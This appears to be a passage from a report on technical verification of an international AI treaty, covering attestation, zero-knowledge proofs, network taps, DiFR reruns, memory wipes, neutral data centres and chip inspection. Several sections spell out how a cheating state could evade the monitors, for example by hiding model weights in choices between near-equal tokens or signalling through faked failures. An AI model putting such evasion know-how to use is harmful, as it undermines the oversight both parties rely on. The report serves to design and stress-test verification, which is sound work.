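Physical access is the other serious weakness. Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated commercial implementations of confidential computing, even though the encryption is supposed to protect data from someone who inspects the computer's memory. An ordinary cloud customer may tolerate this risk, since an attacker would first have to get into the provider's building. In a treaty, however, the Prover owns the building, and it could keep the machines in a government laboratory for years and practise attacks on identical ones.

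Someone who stole a chip's signing key could use it to sign reports for other computers that have no protection. The Verifier could limit this by accepting only keys that belong to chips its inspectors have counted, and by treating two machines with the same key as a violation. A government that extracted keys from its declared chips one by one would still be hard to catch.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

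A zero-knowledge proof convinces the Verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose the Prover has a red ball and a green ball, and the Verifier is colour-blind and suspects that they are the same. The Verifier hides the balls behind its back, either swaps them or leaves them alone, and shows them again. The Prover then says whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, the Prover could only guess and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly in 20 rounds out of 20 would be 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. A Prover that passes every round therefore convinces the Verifier that the balls differ, without revealing which is red.

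Proofs about AI models use the same idea with much more mathematics. The Prover commits to the model weights and writes the computation as a large set of equations linking the weights, the input, the intermediate results and the output. It then proves that all the equations hold. The Verifier tests them at random points, where a false computation would almost certainly fail. The proof can be much smaller than the model. A Verifier who accepts it knows that the committed weights produced this output from this input, no matter who made the chip.

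This would remove the chip's maker as the root of trust for that claim, but it takes a lot of computation. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang presented zkLLM, a system that could prove one inference of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Such a model needs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), or roughly 5 × 10^13 operations for 2,000 tokens. A data-centre chip can perform that many in well under a second, so proving the answer took over a thousand times as long as producing it.

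If proving time grew in proportion to model size, proving one inference of a trillion-parameter model would take about 19 hours on the same hardware. Newer systems have probably reduced these figures, but the figures would have to fall enormously before anyone could prove a whole training run. If proving a step took a thousand times as much computation as running it, a state that trained a model on 100,000 chips would need the equivalent of 100 million chips to prove every step in the same time.

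Sampling makes the computing needed for proofs more manageable. The Prover could commit to all its answers in a Merkle tree, and the Verifier would then pick one in 10,000 at random and ask for proofs of those. If proving an answer takes a thousand times as much computing as producing it, this would add about 10 percent to the total. Out of a million answers, the Verifier would check 100. The chance of catching at least one substitution would be 99.4 percent (1 − 0.95^100) if the Prover had used a different model for 5 percent of the answers, but only about 10 percent if it had done so for 0.1 percent.

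Even with faster software, this method alone could not keep the Verifier's tests secret, because the Prover normally has to see the question to construct the proof. Some methods compute directly on encrypted questions, but they add a lot of computation of their own.

| Method | What the Verifier can check | What both sides must trust | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The file has not changed since a given day | The hash function | Almost none |
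| Confidential computing | Agreed code produced the result | The chip's maker, the physical protection and whoever checks the attestation | Under 5 percent, according to Nvidia |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model produced the result | The mathematics and the proof software | Over a thousandfold in the 2024 example |

The most efficient way to combine these methods is probably to commit to everything, use confidential computing for most checks, and reserve zero-knowledge proofs for small but important computations. For example, a state could prove that the entries in its secret chip register add up to the declared total. The sum takes only a few million additions, far fewer operations than a large model needs to produce a single answer.

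### What the cryptographic discoveries of 2026 change

These methods all assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and AI systems became much better at testing such assumptions in 2026. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview attacked HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), the model needed only a few hours on one server to recover keys for two HAWK-256 test cases, which would let an attacker forge the owner's signature. The attack affected no system in use, but it is a good reason not to base a treaty on a new scheme.

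A more important result came on 30 November, when Anthropic published a new attack on structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind NIST's main standards for resisting quantum computers. These standards include ML-DSA, for signatures, and ML-KEM, for agreeing on encryption keys. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that some organisations have begun to use ML-DSA to sign software and certificates, which is what attestation needs it for.

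The attack does not currently threaten the standards. It runs only on a quantum computer, and its advantage appears as *n*, one measure of the lattice's size, becomes extremely large. The standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength in another way. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a panel of cryptographers, finds that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the weakest versions of the two standards. The panel expects the attack to improve and recommends continuing the move to the new standards. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

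The older signatures that many systems still use may be in more danger. On 2 December, American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use but do not pose an immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency (NSA) also told operators of sensitive government systems to find and replace certain older methods. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the guidance does not call any of these methods broken.

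Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the guidance that signatures and key exchanges based on 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already called for larger curves, so the same list might have appeared without any new attack. Both agree that organisations should move to the new standards quickly. The disagreement matters for attestation because Intel's reports have traditionally used a 256-bit curve, while AMD's use a 384-bit one. If Valsorda is right, someone might eventually forge Intel's reports without physical access to a chip.

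Commitments are at less risk because they depend on hash functions, which use different mathematics from lattices and elliptic curves. The panel's findings concern lattices. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) quotes a passage in which the NSA singled out older methods, all of them for signatures or key exchange. States could also protect themselves with little effort by hashing every file with two unrelated functions, so that a cheater would have to defeat both.

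Commitments can protect old attestations. If a signature method failed in 2030, a Prover could forge a report and date it 2027. But if the two states had placed every report in a Merkle tree and exchanged the root each day, the forgery would not match the root from its claimed date. New reports would still need a new signature method.

Many of the most compact zero-knowledge proofs use elliptic curves, often with a technique called pairing, which is on the NSA's list. Others rely only on hash functions and are usually longer. A treaty that has to last for decades should probably accept the longer proofs.

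Secrecy raises a different problem from forgery, because a rival can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later. Model weights or weapons-related test questions might remain sensitive for a decade, whereas a forged signature is useful only while somebody accepts it. States would therefore want to encrypt the weights and questions with the new standards from the first trial, or carry them to the enclave on a disk.

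Either state might also find an attack and keep it secret. AI companies disclosed the recent discoveries to the US government, and China has no assurance that it would hear of the next one. The practical response is to make every algorithm replaceable. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) extends this to hardware and firmware as well as software. Replacement is difficult for a signing key built into a chip at the factory. The panel also recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that one discovery does not defeat them all.

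### Research needed before states could rely on it

Baker and colleagues think security features in the chips could eventually leave less room for error than any other method of verification. To make this possible, they call for thoroughly vetted, open-source designs for the parts of a chip that check its software, encrypt its data and resist tampering. Both states could then study the designs before relying on them.

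Publishing a design does not show that the factory followed it, so engineers would need a way to scan a finished chip and check its layout against the published design. The test may destroy the chip, so inspectors would probably have to pick random samples from each batch and keep the rest under seal. Chipmakers would also have to include the vetted parts in their leading products, and new designs take years to reach data centres in large numbers.

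Attestation has to work without a company as an intermediary. A useful next trial would repeat the Gemini test with software that outsiders can rebuild in full, an attestation that the evaluator can check independently, and a model spread across many chips. The team would also have to measure what the timing and volume of messages between those chips reveal. Even then, the Verifier would face the open problem of detecting code that looks harmless but hides a forbidden workload.

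Red teams should attack each version with the advantages a government would have, including physical possession of the hardware, spare copies to destroy, and months to work. They also need large budgets, because a system that withstands a small university team might not withstand a national laboratory. If every version fails, confidential computing could still protect commercial secrets. Checks on states' most sensitive data would have to wait for Harack's alternative, in which commitments identify the data and the checks run later in a neutral data centre that both sides guard.

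Commitments need much less research. They mostly lack an agreed format that specifies which records go into the tree, how often the states exchange roots, and which hash functions they use. American and Chinese engineers could settle the format using invented data and publish the software for anyone to test.

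## Recording network traffic and rerunning samples of the work

Confidential computing requires both states to trust the chip's maker. Another approach treats the AI chips as untrusted and puts network taps on the cables that connect them. The taps fingerprint the traffic, and the Prover declares what work produced it. The Verifier then picks random samples of that work to rerun on other machines (recomputation). If a rerun differs from the original by more than rounding can explain, the declaration is probably false.

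### Following one answer through the system

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a gateway for a data centre that answers customers' questions. Prompts arrive encrypted, and the data centre decrypts them near the entrance. The gateway sits just behind that point, where the text is readable. A device in the gateway hashes each prompt on its way in and each answer on its way out, and sends only the hashes to the Verifier as cryptographic commitments. The Prover stores the text and declares which model, settings and software produced each answer.

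On Thursday the Verifier picks this answer at random. The Prover must load the stored text and the model onto a guarded set of machines. These machines hash the text, confirm that it matches Monday's hashes, and run the prompt again. A successful rerun shows only that the declared model produced the answer, so a separate program has to check whether the work was allowed.

The Verifier supplies the hashing device, which handles all of the Prover's secrets, so the Prover needs to know that the device sends out only hashes. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides the light from one fibre into two, gives the Prover a copy of everything the device sends. The Prover computes the same hashes and checks that the copy contains nothing else. The device might still hide a message in the timing or shape of its light pulses, so the Prover's own equipment receives the hashes and retransmits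 them as new pulses. The Verifier places another splitter after that equipment to confirm that the hashes are unchanged.

So each side relies on its own electronics, and both rely on simple optical parts that either can test in a laboratory. This avoids the main weakness of attestation between rivals. But the arrangement still requires guards and inspectors, because the gateway can't record data that leaves through a hidden cable or radio.

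### Which cables to tap

Far less data crosses the edge of a data centre than moves inside it. Cankaya calculates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a unit of 256 Nvidia chips answering questions produces about 385,000 tokens a second. At 250 bytes per token, most of which is repeated formatting, that is 0.77 gigabits a second. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips would send out about 600 gigabits a second. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment to record trading traffic at up to 400 gigabits a second per link, and the German exchange has installed dozens of these devices.

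| Cables tapped | What the traffic shows | Estimated cost, as a share of the data centre | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the data centre and the outside world | Prompts, answers and files going in or out | Under 0.01% | Hidden messages in permitted traffic |
| Between chips and storage | Which models and data the chips load, and when they save a model | 0.3–0.5% | Splitters may leave too little light in the fibre |
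| Between groups of chips | Samples of the numbers that chips exchange during training | 0.2–1.5% | Too much data to record in full |

These are estimates on paper, and they total 0.5 to 2 percent, or roughly $47 million to $190 million for a site like xAI's Colossus 1, which cost about $9.3 billion according to Epoch AI. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets a target for the whole system of less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. Taps on all three networks might cost more than the stricter target allows, even without the guards and the machines for the reruns.

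The inner taps can also miss some traffic. The newest Nvidia racks connect 72 chips with copper cables, which optical splitters cannot tap. Google can link more than 9,000 of its chips in a single group, so Cankaya warns that a whole frontier training run could finish without sending any traffic through a tap placed between groups. Tapping the copper would require help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters, which brings back some of the dependence on suppliers that taps were meant to avoid.

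### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 still leaves 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips also round as they add, though on a much finer scale, and the order in which they add may depend on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is handling.

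Most of these differences are too small to matter. But a model writes by scoring every possible next token, and when two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one it picks. Every later token is then based on different text. In one experiment, 1,000 runs of the same prompt on one large model produced 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always take the highest-scoring token.

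*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to compare answers despite this noise. The trusted machine reads the original prompt and answer instead of writing a new answer. At each position, it checks which token the declared model should have picked given the original text before it, so one changed token doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. Reading a finished text is also often three to five times faster than writing it, because the chip can process many tokens in parallel.

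Models usually pick tokens with some randomness, which would give a cheater an excuse for almost any answer. The Prover and the trusted machine therefore use the same random seed, a number from which both generate identical random values. For each token *i*, the machine adds the model's score ℓ*ᵢ* to a random value *gᵢ* multiplied by the temperature *T*, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. The token with the highest total should win. If the Prover's answer contains token *t*, the divergence at that position is

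*d* = max*ᵢ*(ℓ*ᵢ* + *T* × *gᵢ*) − (ℓ*ₜ* + *T* × *gₜ*)

Suppose "large" has a total of 5.31, "big" has 5.30 and "purple" has 2.30. If the Prover's answer contains "large", the divergence is zero. If it contains "big", the divergence is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it contains "purple", the divergence is 3.01, which suggests a different model or a different seed. The method caps very large divergences, averages over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs.

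Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each setup. When the provider was honest, over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The table shows how much text the method needed to detect four changes. It gives results first for the two smaller models, then for the largest one when the honest runs came from a mix of chips and settings.

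| Undeclared change | Tokens needed, 8-billion-parameter models | 30-billion-parameter model, mixed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights rounded to 4 bits, which makes the model cheaper to run | 100–500 | Detected with a few thousand |
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 | Detected with a few thousand |
| Less precise storage of the conversation in the chip's memory | 1,000–5,000 | Detected |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Up to a few thousand | Not reliably detected |

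The method detected 4-bit rounding within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. AUC measures how well a test separates altered runs from honest ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When the trusted machine used the same chips and software as the provider, the method also detected the temperature change on the largest model. Mixed hardware makes honest runs differ more from each other, and those differences hide small changes.

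A second version of the method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed samples of the numbers inside the model. It detects 4-bit rounding equally well from only two tokens, but the provider has to save extra data while the model runs. A Verifier would want both versions, because Activation-DiFR cannot show that the model wrote the text. A provider could write anything, feed it through the right model and save the resulting numbers.

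These are strong results for catching a company that quietly serves a cheaper model, but a hostile state would be harder to catch. In the tests, every token in an altered batch came from the altered set-up. A state that swapped the model for one answer in a hundred would barely move an average over many answers, so the Verifier would have to judge each answer separately, and a short answer may not contain enough tokens for that. The experiments also covered only inference. A training run adds up numbers from thousands of chips, and each step builds on the one before, so small differences can accumulate.

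### How many samples to rerun

The arithmetic is the same as for inspectors looking for missing chips. If 1 percent of the recorded segments of work hide something forbidden, and a rerun always exposes it, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of catching at least one. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre. If each check covers an answer of 500 tokens, 300 checks cover 150,000 tokens, as many as Cankaya's unit of 256 chips produces in less than half a second.

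False alarms are the harder problem. If an honest segment fails its check only 0.1 percent of the time, 300 checks of a completely honest site still raise at least one false alarm with probability

1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26%

The DiFR experiments allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 1 percent, which is reasonable for a customer checking a supplier. At that rate, a Verifier that made 300 checks a day of honest work would get at least one false alarm on 95 percent of days. Even at a rate of 0.1 percent, it would get about 110 false alarms a year. A treaty would need a stricter threshold than the experiments used, and probably more tokens per check.

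The Verifier can reduce false alarms by repeating each failed check before accusing anyone. If the failures are independent, an honest segment fails both checks one time in a million. At 300 checks a day, the Verifier would then expect one confirmed false alarm about every nine years. Requiring two failures only slightly reduces the chance of catching a cheater. If a rerun exposes a forbidden segment 90 percent of the time, the chance of catching a cheater in 300 checks falls from 93 percent to 91 percent.

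But the failures may not be independent. If the machine that does the reruns has a different type of chip from the Prover's, repeating the work on that machine will probably produce the same harmless difference. The repeat should therefore use the Prover's type of chip, its software and its record of how many requests the chip was handling. A fault in the original computation will also cause every repeat to fail, because the wrong answer is already on record. The Verifier could then check more work from the same chips and hour. A stray bit flip should affect very little of that work, while a swapped model would probably affect much more.

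A cheater could also hide less forbidden work. If only 0.1 percent of segments are forbidden, 300 checks have a 26 percent chance of finding one. An honest site has the same chance of a false alarm, so an alarm that did not recur would be very weak evidence of cheating. A 95 percent chance of finding a forbidden segment would take about 3,000 checks, or ten days at 300 a day. At a site with 100,000 chips, 0.1 percent of the work is what 100 chips could do, which is probably too little to threaten a treaty on large training runs.

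All of this arithmetic applies to work that appears on the record under a false description. Sampling cannot find work that left no record.

### What could leave inside permitted traffic

A state that secretly trained a model in a monitored data centre would want to get the model out. It could hide the weights, a few bits at a time, in traffic that looks normal.

Every packet of internet traffic has fields whose values the sender can partly choose, such as the number from which a connection starts counting. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers. Whoever chose the numbers could use them to send messages, so the two sides generate them together. Each side commits to a string of bits, both reveal their strings, and a device combines them so that each resulting bit is 1 only where the two differ. If the Prover's string is 0110 and the Verifier's is 1010, the result is 1100.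 Neither side can steer the result, because each commits before seeing the other's string. The same procedure could supply the random seeds for DiFR.

The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries little information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates how much could still leak in the worst case from a 200,000-chip site that the cheater fully controls. The last column shows how long it would take to smuggle out a one-terabyte model.

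| Hiding place | Possible leak | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between nearly equal tokens in the model's answers | 40 million bits a second | Under 3 days |
| Number of packets released every 10 milliseconds | About 1,900 bits a second per link, before further limits | About 130 years |
| Faked hardware failures that cut answers short | About 1,000 bits a day | About 20 million years |

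The leak through the model's answers comes from tolerating rounding differences. When "large" and "big" have nearly the same score, the Prover can choose either and blame rounding, and each choice can carry part of a message. The estimated leak is 0.1 bits per token, which adds up to 40 million bits a second at a site producing 400 million tokens a second. In practice a cheater would control fewer of the answers, and Cankaya elsewhere gives a rough figure of about 100 bits a second for a well-constrained link. At that speed, leaking the terabyte would take around 2,500 years. Because these estimates are so far apart, engineers need to measure the leak on real traffic.

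The better remedy is to make reruns exact, which would leave the Prover no leeway to exploit. Some inference software already gives identical results on the same chips with the same settings. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that does this for a leading model, apparently with little loss of speed. The Prover would have to log the software version, the seed and how requests were grouped.

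Even a nearly perfect limit would not stop every useful message. Suppose the Prover secretly tests 1,000 training recipes inside the data centre and wants to know which worked best. Identifying it takes only ten bits, and one faked hardware failure can carry about 13. The gateway also puts no limit on hidden messages going in, so the Prover could send in the code for such a project disguised as customers' prompts. Stopping this kind of research requires checks on what happens inside the data centre.

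### Checking for hidden work inside

Power meters offer one such check. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating a data centre's total computation from measurements such as its power use, and comparing it with the amount the declared work needs. Suppose 1,000 chips, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts, run all day, and the meter records 33.6 megawatt-hours. If reruns of sampled jobs suggest that the declared work should have used only 30, the unexplained 3.6 megawatt-hours would be enough to run about 107 chips all day.

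The result depends on how well the Verifier can predict the 30 megawatt-hours. An error of 5 percent would be 1.5 megawatt-hours, enough to hide the energy use of about 45 chips, or about 4,500 on a site with 100,000 chips. A cheater could also do the declared work efficiently, claim that it took longer, and use the time saved for something else. According to Baker and colleagues, predicting the highest efficiency a given job could reach on a given cluster, and the power it would draw, is an open problem. They also call for suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures. Until that work is done, power readings are most useful for confirming a shutdown.

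A secret project also needs somewhere to store its model between sessions. To remove that storage, the Verifier can make the Prover fill all of a machine's memory with data the Verifier can predict, then ask for the contents of random locations. If the answers are correct and fast enough, the memory had no room for anything else. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* reports Amodo's first tests of this idea.

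The Verifier sends a short seed, and the machine computes a long chain of values from it, each depending on earlier ones. A cheater might keep its model, throw away some of the values and recompute them when asked. The test prevents this by requiring a reply within one millisecond. The processor in Amodo's experiment could do about 40,900 hashes in that time, so the engineers arranged the values so that recomputing any one of them takes at least 65,536 hashes. A Prover with hardware 1.6 times as fast could beat the limit, but the Verifier could shorten it, because replies inside a data centre normally take far less than a millisecond.

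On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, the engineers overwrote more than 1.9 of its 2 gigabytes of memory and all of an attached disk. They then measured the speed on a server with an Nvidia H200 chip and estimated that wiping one tray of the newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, not counting its disks. This estimate replaces an earlier result that left out part of the security requirement. One disk advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 over a full terabyte, which suggests that a tray with 15 terabytes of disk storage would take over 24 hours.

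A 43-minute wipe every day would take up 3 percent of a machine's time. A 24-hour wipe every week would take up 14 percent, which few owners would accept, so data centres might have to keep their disks away from the chips. All connected machines have to be wiped at the same time, or the Prover could move the hidden model from one to the next. The wiping software needs a small amount of memory that stays unwiped, which Amodo hopes to keep below one gigabyte. Amodo has yet to work out how to wipe the memory in network switches.

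### Amodo's pilot and the other designs of 2026

Amodo is combining several of these parts in a pilot, which it describes as a recomputation system with network taps and DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Separate teams work on hashing packets, analysing power use, designing taps and wiping memory. Servers with these chips commonly hold eight each, so the rack probably holds a few dozen at most. When Amodo announced the pilot in 2026, it was still building the system and gave no cost, chip count or detection results. The memory tests are a useful early result from the wider programme, but they do not show whether taps and reruns catch a cheater.

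*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives the closest guide to cost. It estimates that a demonstration gateway would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The parts would cost less than the engineers. At that price, several groups could afford to build competing versions.

A pilot on one rack would be an easy test for DiFR, because the same chips and software can do both the original work and the rerun. The most informative result would be the false-alarm rate over months of ordinary use, because it determines how many samples the parties to a treaty could check without constant disputes. Amodo could also have a separate team use altered models for a small share of answers and try to smuggle a file past the taps. Lucid Computing's testbed would be a good place to repeat these attacks because it has an independent red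 team.

The other designs published in 2026 differ mainly in how much they try to record. The gateway covers only traffic at the edge of the data centre and leaves reruns to others. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* covers the whole process, from taps to reruns to a verdict, and adds optional memory checks. Under its design, no confidential data would leave the Prover's facility, even encrypted. Cankaya's study of taps recommends starting with the edge and then adding the storage network, and treats the links between chips as the hardest part.

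Cankaya wrote or led all three, so their agreement isn't independent support for the approach. Amodo's engineers also commented on the study of taps. This overlap partly reflects how few people work on the problem. In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) refers to "a small group of engineers". A competing design from a team with no part in this work would be valuable, especially if that team were Chinese.

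Researchers disagree over how to handle rounding. Karvonen and colleagues expect that statistical comparison will remain necessary because real services mix different chips and software. The gateway's designers want exact reruns because any tolerance leaves room to hide data. Tolerance is more practical for a commercial customer, but between rival states, the possible leak of 40 million bits a second is a strong argument for exact reruns, even if the Prover has to give up some freedom to change its software. DiFR could serve in the first pilots while engineers find out what drawbacks exact reruns have at scale.

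### From one rack to thousands of chips

The gateway is largely untested at the speeds a data centre needs. Its designers simulated it in software, where it handled about 39 million bits a second. A single link at the edge of a data centre may carry 100 billion, over 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at that speed, so that task is feasible, but nobody had tested the complete gateway in hardware when its designers published it. The gateway would also delay traffic by perhaps 10 to 100 milliseconds. A model typically takes that long to produce one token, so a person chatting with it would hardly notice. The delay would be too long for links between chips during training, so taps there would have to copy samples of the light without delaying the traffic.

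Reliability matters more as the number of taps grows. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 chips might earn $100,000 a day, and a failed tap on its only connection would stop that income. A site with 200,000 chips has nearly 800 such units. If each had one tap that failed once every two years, the site would have more than one failure a day on average, and each would keep a unit offline until someone replaced the tap. Spare taps would prevent most of these outages, at extra cost.

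The Prover would also have to store the traffic that the taps fingerprint. At 600 gigabits a second, a 200,000-chip site would generate about 6.5 petabytes a day, although the repeated formatting should compress well. Traffic between chips is far too large to store, so either the Prover would have to reproduce it exactly on demand or the taps would have to keep samples. According to Baker and colleagues, showing from such traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job is an unsolved problem.

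Confidential computing could also prevent reruns. Nvidia is extending encryption to the links between chips. If the keys never leave the chips, a tap would collect hashes of data that nobody, including the data centre's owner, could later decrypt for a rerun. States that wanted both confidential computing and reruns would need chip makers to build chips that can release old keys to the machines doing the reruns.

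## Equipment and buildings that both sides can trust

Reruns and secret tests need machines that can read the Prover's data without passing it to the Verifier. If only the Prover controls those machines, it can fake the results, and if only the Verifier does, it can steal the data. The two states therefore have to share control of a building, or combine machines so that neither has to trust the other's. They also need to check the equipment and the tests that run on it.

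### A data centre that neither side controls

Harack and colleagues describe a neutral data centre as one run by a third state or an international body, which both the Prover and the Verifier inspect and monitor. They would put it in a country not closely aligned with either side. The location matters because the host can decide which people and equipment reach the site, monitor signals leaving it and, in the worst case, seize it by force. Guards from both sides could protect the building, much as a state guards its own embassy, but they could not stop the host's army. If there were several sites in different countries, no single host could win concessions by threatening to close its own.

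Both sides would check the building and every machine in it against an agreed design. This check has to be very thorough because transmitters are now small enough to hide inside other equipment or to arrive on a tiny drone. The two sides would then guard the entrances together, so that nothing entered or left unless both agreed. Cameras and sensors for sound and vibration would reveal tampering without showing what the chips were computing. Inspectors would return whenever a part needed replacing.

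A check could then work as follows.

1. The Verifier picks a record to which the Prover has already made a cryptographic commitment, such as the log of a training run.
2. The Prover sends the record to the site in encrypted form. It sends the decryption key separately, locked so that only one particular machine there can use it.
3. The Verifier sends its secret test in the same way.
4. The machine checks the record against the commitment. If they don't match, the Prover has failed.
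5. The machine runs the test, releases a single agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail", and erases everything else.

The result is kept this short for the same reason as in the information barriers that engineers built for warheads. But many short answers can together reveal a secret. If each yes-or-no question rules out half of the remaining possibilities, 20 answers can single out one in about a million. The two sides would therefore have to limit the number of questions and combine many tests into one verdict. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* points out that a rigged machine could also fail on purpose and convey one bit with each failure, so the two sides would need to limit the number of breakdowns they allow.

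Some judgements may be too difficult for a program. Harack and colleagues suggest letting a human assessor read selected material inside the building and send out one bit per judgement, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides can see from outside. But nobody can erase what the assessor remembers, so the assessor might have to accept a ban on working for governments or leading AI companies for some years. For the most sensitive secrets, Harack and colleagues consider having the assessor live at an isolated site for years, though they think this would be unworkable in most cases.

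What each side loses by withdrawing depends on what it keeps at the site. If the site only runs checks, the Prover still has its records at home and the Verifier still has its tests. The main danger is that someone seizes data while it is in the machines, so each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy all the memory without asking the other. A cheater could use this right to stop a test it was about to fail. But the Verifier would still hold the commitment and could demand the same record again, so stopping the test would only delay it.

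A state would lose more by withdrawing under a stricter arrangement, in which hardware encrypts each finished model with keys from both sides. The Prover could not use its model until it had passed verification and the Verifier had released its key. If the agreement collapsed first, the Prover might have to train the model again. States could also run large amounts of ordinary AI work on chips in neutral centres, and would lose those chips if they left the agreement. Harack and colleagues see this potential loss as an advantage because it makes states' promises more credible. They suggest that states move their chips to the centres gradually and in step.

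They think construction could start immediately, but several essential parts are unproven. There is no publicly known way to secure an AI data centre against the most capable states, and letting rivals inspect it makes securing it harder. Cutting the site off from all networks would help, but both sides need a continuous stream of readings to know that nobody is tampering with the machines, and those readings could leak secrets. The method also cannot fully check an AI system that uses the internet while it works, because data can enter and leave through the websites it visits. Harack and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether anyone can build such a facility, although several of their verification schemes depend on it.

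### Three machines instead of a neutral building

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a version of Cankaya's working draft posted on the forum LessWrong, proposes putting three small clusters, cut off from all networks, inside the Prover's own data centre instead of at a neutral site. The Prover, the Verifier and a third party would each supply one. Optical splitters would send the same inputs to all three clusters, and a result could leave only if it matched across all three.

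Each side would then need to trust only its own cluster. A false "pass" could be released only if the Verifier's cluster also produced it, and a stolen secret could leak as part of a result only if the Prover's cluster produced the same output.

However, a cheating Prover could rig its cluster to disagree whenever the true answer was "fail". The Verifier would then see a dispute instead of a violation, and would need the third party's result to help show who was at fault. The Verifier's cluster would also read the Prover's secrets, so leaking even a few bits through a hidden channel could matter. The draft responds that the whole installation might fill only three racks, which guards can watch far more closely than a data centre.

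The Verifier has a problem too, because its secret tests would sit in a building its rival owns. The two sides could reasonably rerun declared work at the Prover's site and run the most sensitive tests at a neutral one. Neither arrangement helps with chips the Verifier doesn't know about, an objection a reader raised on the forum. Cankaya agreed that chip tracking has to solve this separately.

### Why nobody can fully inspect a finished chip

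A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. An inspector could photograph one layer with a scanning microscope, strip it off, photograph the next, and compare the resulting map with the design, but it is unclear whether this would work on the most advanced chips. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so finding that one chip matches its design is little evidence that the one made next to it does too.

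Even a complete set of photographs might not reveal that a chip had been sabotaged. Cankaya's draft cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only how the factory treated the silicon, without adding or moving any component. Such a change is nearly impossible to see with an electron microscope. Watching the chips being made would be more reliable, but it would expose the trade secrets of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that dominates advanced chipmaking. Those companies and their governments would resist.

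Inspectors could instead destroy a random sample and use the rest. The table is for a batch of 1,000 chips, assuming that examination always detects an altered one.

| Altered chips in the batch | Chips to destroy for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 29 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 1 | 950 |

Sampling works well against a cheater who has to alter many chips, for example to hide a large training run. It is nearly useless against one who needs to alter only a single chip, for example to copy the data passing between the trusted machines around it.

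### Simpler devices, older factories and open designs

Much of the verification equipment doesn't need advanced chips, because hashing traffic, comparing two strings and reading a sensor are simple tasks. Inspectors can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features than advanced chips have. Older factories also probably have fewer secrets to protect, so engineers from both states could design the devices together and watch the factory make them. Harack and colleagues estimate that these separate devices might take only months of focused work, far less than new features inside AI chips would take.

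Cheap devices also make heavy sampling affordable. The two sides could make twice as many as they need and let the Verifier choose at random which half to inspect and destroy. A single altered device would have a 50 percent chance of being inspected. If a cheater altered ten, the chance of finding at least one would be about 99.9 percent.

However, a simple device is too slow to keep up with everything that AI chips send each other. One solution is to put the untrusted AI chips in a sealed enclosure and use trusted devices to control what goes in and out. Cankaya's draft proposes another solution for reruns, in which a simple trusted device gives the job to a fast untrusted chip without revealing the Prover's declared answer, then compares the two answers itself. A sabotaged chip could still give a wrong answer, but it couldn't copy the declared one.

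The nuclear precedent suggests keeping these devices very simple. According to the draft, arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed with anything more complex than extremely minimal chips. This is Cankaya's main reason for preferring separate machines that check each other.

Even when a chip's design is open, states still need to confirm that the factory followed it, and Baker and colleagues list automatically comparing a scanned chip with its design as an unsolved problem. Harack and colleagues ask whether a leading factory could prove that it had followed an open design exactly without revealing its own methods. If it could, states would no longer have to choose between a fast chip and one they can check.

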